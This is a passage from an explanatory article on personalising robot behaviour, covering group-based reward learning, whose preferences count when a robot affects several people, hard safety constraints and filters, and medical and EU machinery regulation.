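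Kim and colleagues then added noise at two levels, changing 16% and 28% of the labels. Some changes were random flips, while others imitated users who judged a clip mainly by its ending, skipped it or called it borderline. PREC's lead largely persisted. This kind of noise has much the same effect as collecting fewer labels. If all the changes were random flips, 50 labels on clips that the user finds borderline would be about as informative as 23 clean labels at the lower noise level and 10 at the higher. The effect is greatest for individual rewards because they are learned without labels from other users.

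All of this evidence comes from scripts and simulations. Kim and colleagues leave human labels and physical robots to future work, and people may differ in ways the scripts don't. For instance, every script used the same threshold for a good clip. Real users may be strict or lenient, and PREC could put two people with identical trade-offs into different groups because one is stricter.

### When do individual models catch up?

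Kim and colleagues also varied the number of labels per user, though only on the hopper. With 10 to 50 labels per user, PREC did much better overall than either the pooled reward or individual rewards. Individual rewards improved steadily with more labels, and at 500 per user they achieved the highest mean utility and Nash welfare. Individual rewards therefore overtook PREC somewhere between 50 and 500 labels per user, at least for this robot and these scripted users.

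Asking a user for five hundred labels may be feasible. At Christiano and colleagues' rate of three to five seconds per answer, it would take 25 to 42 minutes. Some owners would spend that long on a robot they use every day, but probably not for each new task.

With few labels, the pooled reward was among the best methods for the worst-off 30% of users, but its score for them dropped sharply between 100 and 500 labels per user. Kim and colleagues attribute this to increasingly conflicting labels, but the users were no more divided than before. The pooled reward may have happened to produce a compromise while it was still vague, then matched the majority's preferences more closely as extra labels made it more precise.

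A robot doesn't have to switch abruptly from a group's reward to a personal one. It can average the two estimates, giving the personal one more influence as answers accumulate. If the weights of users in a group typically differ from the group's average by s, the best share for the personal estimate is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + 1/n}$$

when the group's average is known precisely. With s = 0.05, as in the first example, the share is 11% after 50 answers and 56% after 500. The robot would also need a policy that can act on the blended weights, such as a weight-conditioned policy. PREC has only one fixed policy per group, so a user's 500th label can move them to another group but can't otherwise change how their robot behaves.

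### Users who fit no group

PREC assigns every user to a group, however poor the match. Suppose a manufacturer uses two groups, with plan A for users who prefer speed and plan C for those who prefer quiet. A user who weights the two equally (0.5, 0.5) gets 0.5 from either plan, but would have got 0.6 from the shared plan B. Grouping therefore leaves this user worse off than a single reward for everybody would.

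A third group could solve this problem, but the manufacturer decides how many groups there are. Kim and colleagues present this as an advantage because it lets the manufacturer limit the number of policies it has to validate. More groups would match users more closely but leave fewer labels for each reward. The manufacturer could choose the number by holding back some of each user's labels, testing how well their group's reward predicts those labels, and adding groups until the predictions stop improving.

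Someone with rare preferences might still not get a suitable group. PREC is designed to explain as many labels as possible, and one user among thirty supplies only a thirtieth of the labels. Splitting a large group in two may improve the overall fit more than creating a group for one unusual person. The users a pooled reward fits worst may therefore benefit least from grouping.

Mean utility can hide this. On the ant, PREC's mean utility was 0.47, but the worst-off 30% (nine users) averaged 0.17. Kim and colleagues don't report the best utility these users could have had, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the grouping.

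The probabilities that PREC uses to assign users don't reveal a poor match either, because they only compare groups with each other. Suppose one group's reward gives each of a user's labels a probability of 0.5, and the other group's gives 0.4. If the groups are equally common, after 20 labels the user would have a 99% probability of being assigned to the first group, even though neither reward predicts their labels better than a coin toss.

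A better check is how well the chosen group predicts the user's labels in absolute terms, much as Bobu and colleagues' robot checks whether any of its available weights explain a correction. If the match is poor, the robot could ask for more labels and fit a personal reward. But the users whom the groups serve worst would then have to do the most labelling, and the manufacturer would have to validate another policy for each of them.

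## Whose preferences should count when the robot affects several people?

Personalising a robot means deciding, deliberately or not, how much the preferences of everyone else in the room count. A chatbot can give two users different answers to the same question, and neither has to read the other's. But two people in the same kitchen both experience the robot's path, speed and noise, so fitting its behaviour to one of them also determines how it behaves around the other.

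People can have different relationships with the same robot. The owner paid for it but may live elsewhere, for example if a daughter buys a robot for her father. The current user is whoever gives the instruction. In care work, a caregiver may direct the robot while it lifts or washes a care recipient. Other household members live with its everyday behaviour, while bystanders such as visitors may encounter it only once. One person can hold several of these roles, and methods for learning "the user's" weights are least controversial when one person holds them all.

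Suppose a parent wants something fetched at night while a child sleeps in the next room. If the parent thinks only of their own convenience, their weights on speed and quiet are (0.8, 0.2). The child's weights, if the child could state them, would be (0.1, 0.9). The original three plans then have these values:

| Plan | Parent | Child | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (fast, noisy) | **0.8** | 0.1 | 0.9 |
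| B (compromise) | 0.6 | 0.6 | **1.2** |
| C (slow, quiet) | 0.2 | **0.9** | 1.1 |

Each way of counting people picks a different plan, even though the robot knows everybody's weights exactly. Better preference learning can't resolve this.

### Serving the person who gives the instruction

There are good reasons for a robot to serve only its user. It has the most information about that person's preferences, the user can correct it when it gets them wrong, and it is clear who is responsible for what it does. Equality is a further reason when the user is disabled. Somebody who can walk to the kitchen at midnight decides how much noise to make without needing the household's approval. A robot that weighed everyone's comfort before fetching a glass of water would give its user less freedom than other people have.

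*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* supports part of this view. It argues that little is lost if each person runs an AI system aligned with their own goals, provided the system places only a small burden on others. That fits a robot whose owner lives alone, or a setting such as the robot's voice when nobody else can hear it.

Some of the harm from a user's choice can fall on other people. In the example, the parent gains 0.2 by choosing A over B, and the child loses 0.5. People who make noise themselves hear it and may meet an annoyed relative in the hallway, but a parent who has sent a robot may notice neither the noise nor the annoyance. The problem is worse in care work, because the caregiver often gives the instruction while the robot handles someone else's body. Serving the user would then put the caregiver's preferences first on matters that most people would leave to the care recipient.

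### Adding up everyone's interests

The obvious alternative is to count everyone the robot affects. This is appealing because it is impartial, and in the example it leads to the plan that both people can tolerate. The usual difficulties of combining preferences, including Arrow's theorem and the choice of welfare rule, apply to a household as well as to a population.

In an *assistance game*, a robot acts on behalf of a person but starts out uncertain about that person's payoffs. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to any number of people, called principals. The principals act first, and the robot infers each person's preferences from those actions. It then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs.

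People may act misleadingly in the first stage to influence the second. To do so, they have to choose options they like less, and Fickinger and colleagues examine how far this discourages dishonesty. The three plans suggest that it depends on how long the robot will work. Suppose somebody with weights (0.2, 0.8) prefers to do a chore the slow, quiet way. If they do it that way, the others' preferences will prevail and the robot will use plan A. If they pretend to favour B, the robot will use B. By pretending, they lose 0.2 on each day they do the chore themselves but gain 0.4 on each day the robot does it. After a ten-day demonstration, they gain overall if the robot works for more than five days, and a household robot might work for years.

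Gibbard's theorem implies that a deterministic voting rule with at least three possible outcomes is either a dictatorship or open to strategic voting. A second paper titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), presents a way to avoid this by learning people's preferences from their own work. Nobody is a dictator, more than two outcomes remain possible, and honesty is each person's best strategy whatever the others do. But everyone has to do some of the work first, so the method can't include a sleeping child, a visitor or someone too frail to do the chore.

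Adding up people's answers can mislead a robot even when the answers are honest. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes preferences about one's own welfare from preferences that take other people into account, and notes that the standard argument for summing utilities fits the first kind best. In the earlier sections, the parent's stated weights at midnight were about (0.2, 0.8) because the parent cared about the child's sleep. If the robot adds those weights to the child's own, the totals become 0.3 for A, 1.2 for B and 1.7 for C, and the robot switches to the slowest plan because it has counted the child's sleep twice.

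Another problem is comparing one person's gain with another's loss. This is sometimes easy, as in the same paper's example of someone who finds a mask inconvenient when going without it would make another person severely ill. It is much harder when a father wants to finish the cleaning tonight and a teenager wants to be left alone.

The paper still treats what people tell a system as information about what matters, but this leaves designers free to weight the answers unequally. Designers could ask only the people a harm would affect most, who also tend to know most about it, or give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. A robot that lifts people, for example, might learn its grip from care recipients and ignore what caregivers think looks gentle.

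### Freedom within public limits

A third position lets users have their way, but only inside limits that other people set. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, develop it for language models, with three tiers:

1. Law sets the outer limits. No one may personalise a model to incite genocide, for example.
2. Within the law, each provider sets its own limits, based on its ethics, its community's norms or its commercial interests.
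3. Users decide whatever is left, such as how complex or how long the answers are.

A lower tier can't override a higher one. Unlike either of the previous positions, this scheme protects bystanders by a rule, without their having to tell the robot anything. It also spares a household from negotiating every errand. Kirk and colleagues note that one can read John Stuart Mill's harm principle as permitting personalisation as long as it harms nobody else, though they leave a full philosophical defence of the limits to others.

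The scheme transfers awkwardly to robots, because fewer of the settings in the third tier affect only the user. Someone who makes a chatbot's style blunt mostly changes what they themselves read, but someone who makes a robot move abruptly affects everyone it passes. If the law banned every setting that bothers other people, owners could adjust very little. A ban on only serious harm would probably still allow plan A, so it wouldn't settle the case of the parent and child. Manufacturers might protect bystanders through the middle tier, but they have commercial reasons to favour their customers.

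### Norms that fit the robot's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that the people with a stake in that role should negotiate those standards. For example, a driverless car should follow the rules of the road. An assistant should mainly promote the interests of the person it assists, without endangering others. It may try to talk an angry user out of causing harm, and refuse a direct request to hurt someone.

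The paper points out that researchers often train systems this way already, whatever they call it. Labellers who judge how well a robot achieves its goal are assessing its performance in a role, not necessarily reporting what they would want from their own robot. Standards are also easier to work with than everybody's preferences. People can debate a short list of requirements without discussing how engineers train the robot, and the robot needs to learn only those requirements, not a complete set of preferences for each person it meets.

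For robots, the main advantage of role-based standards is that they can justify treating people differently. A standard for care robots might require the care recipient's consent before the robot touches them, no matter who gave the instruction. Neither maximising the sum of everyone's utilities nor following the current user's preferences guarantees this.

But people may not agree on the standards. The paper replies that designers can use norms people would hypothetically accept, and that agreeing on norms should be easier than agreeing how to rank every outcome. It adds that disagreement matters little when systems hardly affect outsiders, since everyone can then have their own. This last reply is the weakest for robots, because people who share a room can't each decide separately what the robot does there. Norms can also be vague or unjust. "Be considerate at night" rules out plan A but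 doesn't help choose between B and C. The paper also warns that many social norms are oppressive, so a robot that copied a household's customs might learn that one member's comfort always comes last.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, since the ideal assistant serves its user within limits. In practice, they disagree mainly about behaviour that is lawful but inconvenient for somebody else, which probably covers most of what a home robot does. Leaving such behaviour entirely up to the user is hard to defend when the other people affected can't object. Role norms at least give the robot a reason to consider those people, though someone still has to turn the norms into numbers.

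### What people want from their own car and from other people's

Research on driverless cars provides the best-known evidence that people's views depend on how a decision would affect them. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of people in the United States about crashes in which a car must either kill pedestrians or sacrifice its own passenger.

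In the first survey, 76% of the 182 participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save just one pedestrian. Participants in the third survey, who imagined riding with a family member, still rated the sacrifice as moral on average. However, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice its passengers was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would always protect them.

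The fourth survey asked participants to divide 100 points between ways of programming a car. Participants gave killing the passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone wants others to follow a rule that they are tempted to avoid themselves.

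Making the rule compulsory was unpopular too. In the final survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without the regulation and 21 with it. The researchers warn that regulation could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of cars that would prevent many ordinary accidents.

Critics have questioned how much these answers reveal. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions against drawing early conclusions from public surveys, which may not reflect the real situation. A published commentary, also titled *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, objects that the scenarios gave only partial information. It also argues that researchers should ask both what people would buy and what they would want others to buy. The fourth survey had already included a similar question, and the gap appeared there too. A larger omission, identified in *Risk of Injury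 in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, is that most such experiments ignore the risk of injury to the people involved. In Bonnefon and colleagues' scenarios, everyone knows for certain who will die.

Later experiments confirm that perspective matters but suggest that people are less selfish than the purchase figures imply. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), participants in a virtual driving task could sacrifice themselves, and they generally spared as many people as they could.

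In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) randomly assigned participants to imagine being the passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Participants then looked at sketches of unavoidable crashes and chose whom the car should sacrifice. In four experiments, each with 312 to 388 people, participants imagining themselves as a pedestrian were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those imagining themselves as the passenger were the least willing. Because the positions were assigned at random, they must have caused the difference.

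Yet when the choice was between saving one passenger and saving two or more pedestrians, most participants wanted to save the pedestrians, including most of those who imagined being the passenger. In a further experiment, Mayer and colleagues used a questioning technique that hides individual answers and found no sign that people were only pretending to be selfless. This doesn't contradict the earlier surveys, because someone can believe that a car should sacrifice them and still decline to buy it.

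The result of personalisation depends on whom researchers ask. A company that learns a car's trade-offs from its buyers will collect the passenger's view but not the pedestrian's, even if the buyers answer honestly. The same could happen with home robots, though perhaps to a lesser degree, since the stakes are lower and most people care about those they live with.

### Should passengers choose the car's ethics?

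Philosophers and lawyers have debated whether each passenger should choose how a car behaves in such a crash, or whether the state should impose one rule. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) explore the first option in *The Ethical Knob*, where they imagine a control that passengers can turn from altruistic through impartial to egoistic. It works like a weight vector with one entry per person instead of one per objective. The passenger's life gets a weight of x and a third party's gets 1 − x, and the car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death.

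In their example, x is 0.6. Swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger, which gives an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Staying on course has a 0.9 chance of killing a pedestrian, which gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7, the expected loss from staying on course would be 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the car would stay on course. An impartial car would still swerve, because 0.5 is less than 0.7, so the passenger's mild preference for their own life changes who is likely to die.

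The knob also affects who is liable. A human driver who saves themselves at a pedestrian's expense can often claim necessity, a legal defence for people in immediate danger. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this defence would always apply to a programmer who made the same choice in advance, because the programmer was never in danger. It might cover a passenger who set the knob, though the passenger could still owe compensation. Contissa and colleagues also expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings. Like the auction-style charges for labellers, these premiums would make people pay for some of the risk they shift to others.

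The main argument against personal settings is that they leave everyone worse off. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a version of it by Gogoll and Müller, who compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each year one rider in a million faces a crash that will kill either the rider or five pedestrians, and that everyone rides and walks equally often. The table gives one person's yearly risk of death, per million:

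| Your car | Everyone else's cars impartial | Everyone else's cars protective |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 1 | 6 |
| Protective | **0** | **5** |

A car that protects its occupants lowers your risk whatever cars other people choose. But if everyone chooses such a car, the risk rises from 1 to 5. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require all cars to minimise harm.

Bracanović rejects both personal and compulsory settings. Personal settings would mostly be selfish and would use other people merely as a means to the passenger's survival. A compulsory setting would take a life-or-death moral decision away from individuals, and would still use some people as a means to save others. It might also frighten the public, much as people would avoid hospitals if doctors sometimes killed one patient to provide organs for five. Bracanović prefers a car that has no rule for choosing one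 life over another.

Such a car still has to act somehow, and Contissa and colleagues point out that when designers fix its behaviour in advance, letting it continue is as much a choice as making it swerve. Bracanović could reply that a rule such as "brake and stay in lane" at least doesn't rank people. A robot at home can't avoid everyday trade-offs between people in a similar way, because any speed it uses will suit some better than others.

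Germany has tried to settle part of the question publicly. According to Mayer and colleagues, a government ethics commission's guidelines forbid cars from sacrificing people who create no traffic risk, such as pedestrians, to save those who do. Mayer and colleagues take the guidelines to neither require nor forbid sacrificing a few people to save many, but Bracanović quotes a passage that rejects it. The commission's report contributed to Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) refers to that law's "(non-)regulation" of such dilemmas.

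The public didn't fully share the commission's principle. Participants in a study by Mayer and colleagues became more willing to sacrifice a lone pedestrian as the number of passengers increased. The principle is still a good example of a role norm, because it places the burden on whoever introduces the danger. In a home, that would be the person who sends the robot.

The prisoner's dilemma argument is less useful for household robots because it relies on people switching roles. Everyone who rides in a car is sometimes a pedestrian, so an impartial rule protects them too. But a bedridden care recipient never becomes the caregiver, and a small child never gives the robot orders. The people who command the robot may gain nothing by agreeing to an impartial rule, so the case for one has to rest on fairness.

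### When a caregiver and a care recipient disagree

*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that weighs people's reasons as well as their preferences. The robot tests older adults for frailty. When a test goes wrong, the caregiver may want to repeat it to get an accurate result, while the care recipient may be tired, unwell or in a hurry.

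Each argument gets a *base score* τ between 0 and 1, and can support or attack other arguments. The two options, repeating the test and not repeating it, also count as arguments and start with equal scores. To find an argument's final strength σ, the program adds up the strengths of its supporters and subtracts those of its attackers, which gives E. It then calculates

$$\sigma = \begin{cases} \tau + (1-\tau)\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E > 0 \\[2ex] \tau - \tau\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E \le 0 \end{cases}$$

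Support therefore moves an argument towards 1, and attack moves it towards 0. The robot chooses the option with the higher final strength.

In one example, every base score is 0.5. The caregiver has two arguments for repeating tests: the robot sometimes measures inaccurately, and people deserve a second chance. The care recipient has one argument against repeating them, being short of time. For repeating, E is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so its strength rises to 0.6. For not repeating, E is −0.5 and the strength falls to 0.4, so the robot decides to repeat the tests.

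Then the care recipient loses their balance. This observation activates an argument that they might fall, and also supports it, which raises its strength to 0.6. The risk of falling counts against repeating, so E becomes 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The robot changes its decision:

| Situation | E for repeating | Repeat | Don't repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss of balance | 0.5 | **0.600** | 0.400 |
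| After the loss of balance | −0.1 | 0.495 | **0.505** |
| After, with the caregiver's two arguments at 0.6 | 0.1 | **0.505** | 0.495 |

The first two rows are from Civit and colleagues. The last row applies their formula to slightly higher base scores for the caregiver, and the robot goes back to repeating the test despite signs that the person might fall. The method makes it easy to see why the robot decided as it did, and a new argument takes effect without retraining. But the outcome can depend on a difference of a tenth of a point in scores that somebody had to choose.

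If people score their own arguments, they have a reason to exaggerate. In another example from the paper, a busy caregiver gives "too many patients are waiting" a score of 0.9, which outweighs the care recipient's wish for an accurate result at 0.7. When some patients cancel, the caregiver lowers the score to 0.6 and the robot's decision reverses. This works only because the caregiver scores honestly. If experts set the scores instead, they may trust caregivers more on questions of health, and Civit and colleagues warn that this could systematically override care recipients' autonomy.

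Equal scores aren't neutral either, because they favour whoever has more arguments. Before the loss of balance, the care recipient's single argument could at best produce a tie, even with the maximum score of 1. A caregiver could gain an advantage by splitting one reason into two. The person who draws the connections also has influence, because arguments linked directly to an option count for far more than those that act through other arguments. Civit and colleagues suggest that a future version could try to detect manipulation.

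Their design is cautious. They calculated the result for every combination of arguments at equal scores. When the caregiver wanted to repeat the test and the care recipient didn't, the robot chose not to repeat it in 83% of combinations, and in 92% when the two swapped sides. Most of this caution comes from the argument about falling. Every combination counts equally in these percentages, however common it is in practice, so they aren't estimates of how often real patients would get their way.

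A deeper objection is that some reasons shouldn't be weighed against others at all. The care recipient could argue that they don't feel safe doing the physical tests. If this argument replaced the one about time, with the same base score, the caregiver's two arguments would still win unless the robot had observed a risk of falling. Under most norms of care, a patient's refusal to do a physical test ends the discussion, whereas here it is one consideration among several.

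The arguments came from sessions with healthcare professionals and care recipients, and from observing tests in progress. But the paper's case study uses calculated outcomes, and no caregiver or care recipient judged the robot's decisions. It therefore shows that the method responds sensibly to new information, but not that people would accept the results as fair.

The patients in the waiting room have no arguments of their own in this system, so their time counts only if the caregiver mentions it. Similarly, the child's sleep counts only through the weight the parent gives to quiet. Designers could imagine what the absent people would say, as Han and colleagues did by having language models write the reactions of everyone in a household scene. Mayer and colleagues offer a better start because they ask real people to judge from a randomly assigned position. For a home robot, researchers could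 go further and have some participants try to sleep in the next room while others choose the settings.

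## What should no user be able to change?

In *Promptable Behaviors*, a user who is late for a meeting gives time efficiency a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 0. Hwang and colleagues describe the safety objective as avoiding collisions and places where the robot could get stuck. They let users give up safety but not success, although most people would expect both.

Their supplement shows that the safety score penalises the robot for entering cluttered places, not for collisions. At each step, the program lays a grid about three metres across around the robot and counts the points that the robot can't reach. If there are enough of them, the robot loses 0.005 for each one. Even a weight of 1 on safety would not rule out collisions. A robot that hits a lone chair in an open room may lose nothing, and the penalty stops once the target is in view, so it doesn't discourage a careless final approach.

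The difference between a small safety weight and a weight of zero is also larger than it looks. With 40 unreachable points nearby, the safety penalty is 0.2 per step, twenty times the time penalty. In one of the worked examples for the language model, a hurried user has weights of 0.6 on time and 0.1 on safety. The weighted penalties are 0.006 for time and 0.02 for safety, so safety still matters more. With a weight of zero, safety wouldn't matter at all. In the main tests every objective had some weight, and the robot's safety score was nearly as high when time had priority (0.77) as when safety did (0.83). Those tests don't show that hurried users get a reckless robot, but they don't cover the weights of 1, 0 and 0.

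### Putting a limit outside the weights

A *hard constraint* is a requirement that the robot must meet whatever the weights are. Suppose that plans A, B and C lead the robot to bump into someone on 20, 4 and 1 of every 1,000 errands. In *constrained optimisation*, the program looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[w\cdot r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \le d$$

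Here c is the harm on an errand (1 if the robot bumps into someone, 0 if not), d is the limit, and 𝔼 means the average over many errands. The user's weights affect only the first part. The table shows what happens if every plan must meet the limit.

| Limit per 1,000 errands | Plans available | Weights (0.8, 0.2) | Weights (0.5, 0.5) | Weights (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | A | B | C |
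| 5 | B, C | **B** | B | C |
| 2 | C | **C** | **C** | C |
| 0.5 | none | – | – | – |

A limit of 5 lowers the first user's reward by 0.2 and doesn't affect the others' rewards. A limit of 2 leaves no choice, and with a limit of 0.5 the robot has to decline the errand.

A noise limit works the same way. If the robot must score at least 0.5 on quiet at night, the parent with the sleeping child can no longer choose plan A but can still choose B or C. A parent who thinks only of their own convenience then gets B, which also has the highest total value for parent and child, and nobody has to estimate the child's weights.

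The formula limits average harm, so it is slightly more permissive than the table. A robot could use plan A on one errand in 16 and B on the rest, and still average exactly 5 collisions per 1,000. To prevent this, an engineer has to apply the limit to each plan separately.

During training, programs often enforce such a limit by subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward and raising it until the robot complies. The penalty resembles a weight on safety, but the program sets it, and the right value depends on the user. A user with weights (0.8, 0.2) stops preferring A to B once the penalty reaches 12.5 units of reward per collision. For a user with weights (1, 0), the penalty must reach 25. A fixed penalty of 15 would therefore restrain the first user's robot but not the second's.

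The same problem affects a *minimum safety weight*, which is easier to add to an existing system. Suppose safety is a third objective, on which A scores 0 and B scores 0.8, and a hurried user gives safety the minimum weight m and speed the rest. Plan A's total reward is then 1 − m and plan B's is 0.6 + 0.2m, so the robot switches to B only if m is above one third. A minimum of 0.2 would not change its choice. In a house where B scores only 0.3 on speed, the minimum would have to be above about 0.47.

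Under a *strict priority ordering*, the robot minimises harm first and uses the weights only to break ties. Everyone then gets plan C, even if it is only slightly safer than B. Taken literally, the rule would keep the robot still, because a stationary robot bumps into nobody. A practical version treats all plans below some harm threshold as equally safe, which gives the same results as the table whenever at least one plan qualifies. If no plan qualifies, the robot picks the least harmful one, which matters when it is already carrying someone and can't decline the task.

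A *safety filter* is a separate program that checks each action before the robot carries it out. If the policy proposes action a in situation s, the filter picks

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \lVert a' - a \rVert$$

which is the closest action in the set that it considers safe. Suppose a robot checks its surroundings every 0.2 seconds and can slow down by 0.5 metres per second each second. It needs 0.35 metres to stop from a speed of 0.5 metres per second. If an obstacle is only 0.2 metres away, the filter caps its speed at 0.36 metres per second, whatever the user's weights.

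A filter can't respond to a person the sensors miss, and it covers only the hazards that engineers have modelled. Stopping isn't always safe, since a humanoid that freezes in mid-stride may fall on someone. But a filter protects people from collisions with a slow wheeled robot much more reliably than a weight does.

### Is collision avoidance guaranteed or only learned?

Sethuraman and colleagues call reaching the goal and avoiding collisions "non-negotiable constraints". To enforce them, they rely on the policy's training and on a language model that checks new rules. Neither monitors the robot's movements as it drives, so the robot has learned to avoid collisions but isn't guaranteed to do so. The language model could reject "ignore the furniture", for example, but an acceptable request for a short route might still produce a low weight on distance from objects.

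Their policy builds on the work of de Heuvel and colleagues, whose users can't change the penalty of 1,000 for a collision but can change what the robot gains by taking risks. With all the adjustable weight on efficiency, the robot loses 10 units per step and takes five steps a second, so saving one second is worth 50 units, which roughly offsets a 5% chance of a collision. In simulation, the robot also drove closer to obstacles when the user wanted it to stay far from people. De Heuvel and colleagues acknowledge that it accepted a higher collision risk to keep that distance.

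Their robot still avoided every collision in simulation, but the penalty alone doesn't explain this. Two simpler policies trained with the same penalty collided in 44% and 53% of runs, and the better method collided in 2.7% of runs when the robot didn't receive the person's position. Safety therefore also depends on the training method and the sensors.

A clean record also doesn't rule out rare failures. With no collisions in 3,300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,100, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot that made 20 trips a day would collide about once every two months. Sethuraman and colleagues made 45 runs on a real robot, across nine combinations of place and preference. Even if all 45 were free of collisions, the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

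### When a mistaken preference can hurt someone

When a preference determines how much force a robot applies, a mistake about that preference becomes a safety problem, as Nguyen and colleagues point out in their review of humanoids that learn after deployment. A robot that wrongly infers that its user likes a firm grip may bruise them, while one that wrongly infers a liking for long routes wastes time.

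Nguyen and colleagues describe one system, GentleHumanoid, that takes a force limit as an input, which varied between 5 and 15 newtons in training. At 5 newtons the robot can hold a balloon, and at 15 it can help someone stand up. On a real robot, the arm gave way at about 10 newtons, compared with 24.6 and 51.1 for two stiffer controllers. Nguyen and colleagues favour explicit inputs like this because people can inspect and reverse them without retraining the robot.

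The lowest setting isn't always the safest, because a robot that yields too easily while helping someone out of a chair could let them fall. The permitted range therefore has to depend on the task and the person's body, and the user can choose only within that range.

The robot can also require more evidence before it acts on a preference that could cause injury. Suppose a firmer grip gains 0.2 if the user wants it and loses 5 if they don't. The robot should use the firmer grip only if the odds that the user wants it are at least 25 to 1, or about 96%. In the earlier example with two possible owners, each answer multiplied the odds by about 1.8, so reaching that threshold would take six consistent answers. For a harmless preference with equal gains and losses, one answer would be enough.

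Following a preference can also be harmful, even when the robot has understood it perfectly. During rehabilitation, an exoskeleton that does more of the work may feel better today but give the patient less exercise. If the robot learns only from comparisons of comfort, it will gradually take over the work. Adding exercise as another objective doesn't solve this, because the patient's answers about comfort would also determine how much weight exercise gets. A therapist could instead set a minimum level of effort for the patient, and the robot could choose the most comfortable way of walking that meets it.

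Existing devices give therapists this kind of role. A physical therapist can configure and adjust the Indego exoskeleton through a wireless app, according to a summary of its submission to the US medical regulator published by Innolitics. That role doesn't entitle the therapist to overrule a refusal. An informed patient may decide that an exercise isn't worth the pain, and should always be able to stop. But a robot can't infer that decision from a few ratings of how comfortable each step felt.

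Nguyen and colleagues would also apply hard constraints to learning. In their framework, a robot that updates itself after deployment must check every proposed update and reject any that would take it outside a set of safe states. They report that existing systems don't explicitly prevent updates from weakening safety-critical abilities. A robot that starts with a safe policy could therefore become less safe as it adapts to its user.

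### What regulators require

In the United States, powered leg exoskeletons for medical use are prescription devices. The medical regulator, the FDA (2015), put them in class II in June 2014, so manufacturers must meet special controls written for this type of device. The FDA's product database still lists them in that class. The rule, 21 CFR 890.3480 (text in LegalFix's *Powered lower extremity exoskeleton*), requires manufacturers to verify and validate the software, analyse its hazards, and test mechanical, electrical and battery safety.

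The device's labelling must also summarise its clinical tests, according to FindLaw's *Powered lower extremity exoskeleton*. It must cover adverse events and the study conditions, such as the level of supervision, the terrain and whether people used the device indoors or outdoors. These requirements make it harder to justify settings that nobody tested, though none is specific to personalisation. If an exoskeleton learned a way of walking very different from those in the clinical study, the study would provide little evidence of its safety. Kim and colleagues cite these controls as a reason to prefer a few policies.

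ISO 13482 is the main international standard for non-medical robots at home. The first edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry them. It requires manufacturers to reduce risks to an acceptable level. The second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends the standard to service robots in homes and businesses, excluding industrial and medical ones. It was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026, but the certification company Intertek already refers to a 2026 edition in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so the new version may now be in force.

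An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has separate clauses on collisions, physical contact, noise, mental stress and autonomous decisions. It addresses autonomous decisions in a fixed order: safe design, protective measures, information for users, then verification and validation. A warning in the manual that some weights are dangerous would therefore not be an adequate substitute for a safer design.

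The European Union's Machinery Regulation comes closest to setting out what users may change. It replaces a 2006 directive and becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment. Neither the operator nor the machine may then change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Some household appliances fall under other EU rules, so whether the regulation applies to a particular home robot may depend on how the law classifies it.

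Under these rules, a user could choose between plans B and C, but could not raise the collision limit to get plan A. The manufacturer has to design for reasonably foreseeable misuse, so it can't simply blame a user who sets caution to zero. Most machines need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. This gives some protection to a care recipient who can reach the button, even if a caregiver gave the robot its instruction.

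The European Union adds requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". These machines must stay within their defined task and movement space, people must be able to correct them at all times, and they must record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. But the Regulation doesn't define the term, as Intertek (2025) points out, so it is unclear whether the requirements cover a robot with a frozen policy that only updates its estimate of the user's weights.

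According to a summary by the European Parliament, machinery needs an assessment by an independent body if self-evolving machine learning ensures a safety function. A manufacturer might avoid this requirement by using a fixed filter for safety and letting the learning affect only style. That would give companies a commercial reason to keep preferences and safety separate.

These rules mostly concern injury and ill health, and give less protection against nuisance. The EU requires manufacturers to minimise the risks from noise, but they must state the actual level at a workstation only if it exceeds 70 decibels. A robot could stay well below that and still wake a child. The requirement to reduce discomfort and psychological stress applies to the machine's operator, so it wouldn't cover the child.

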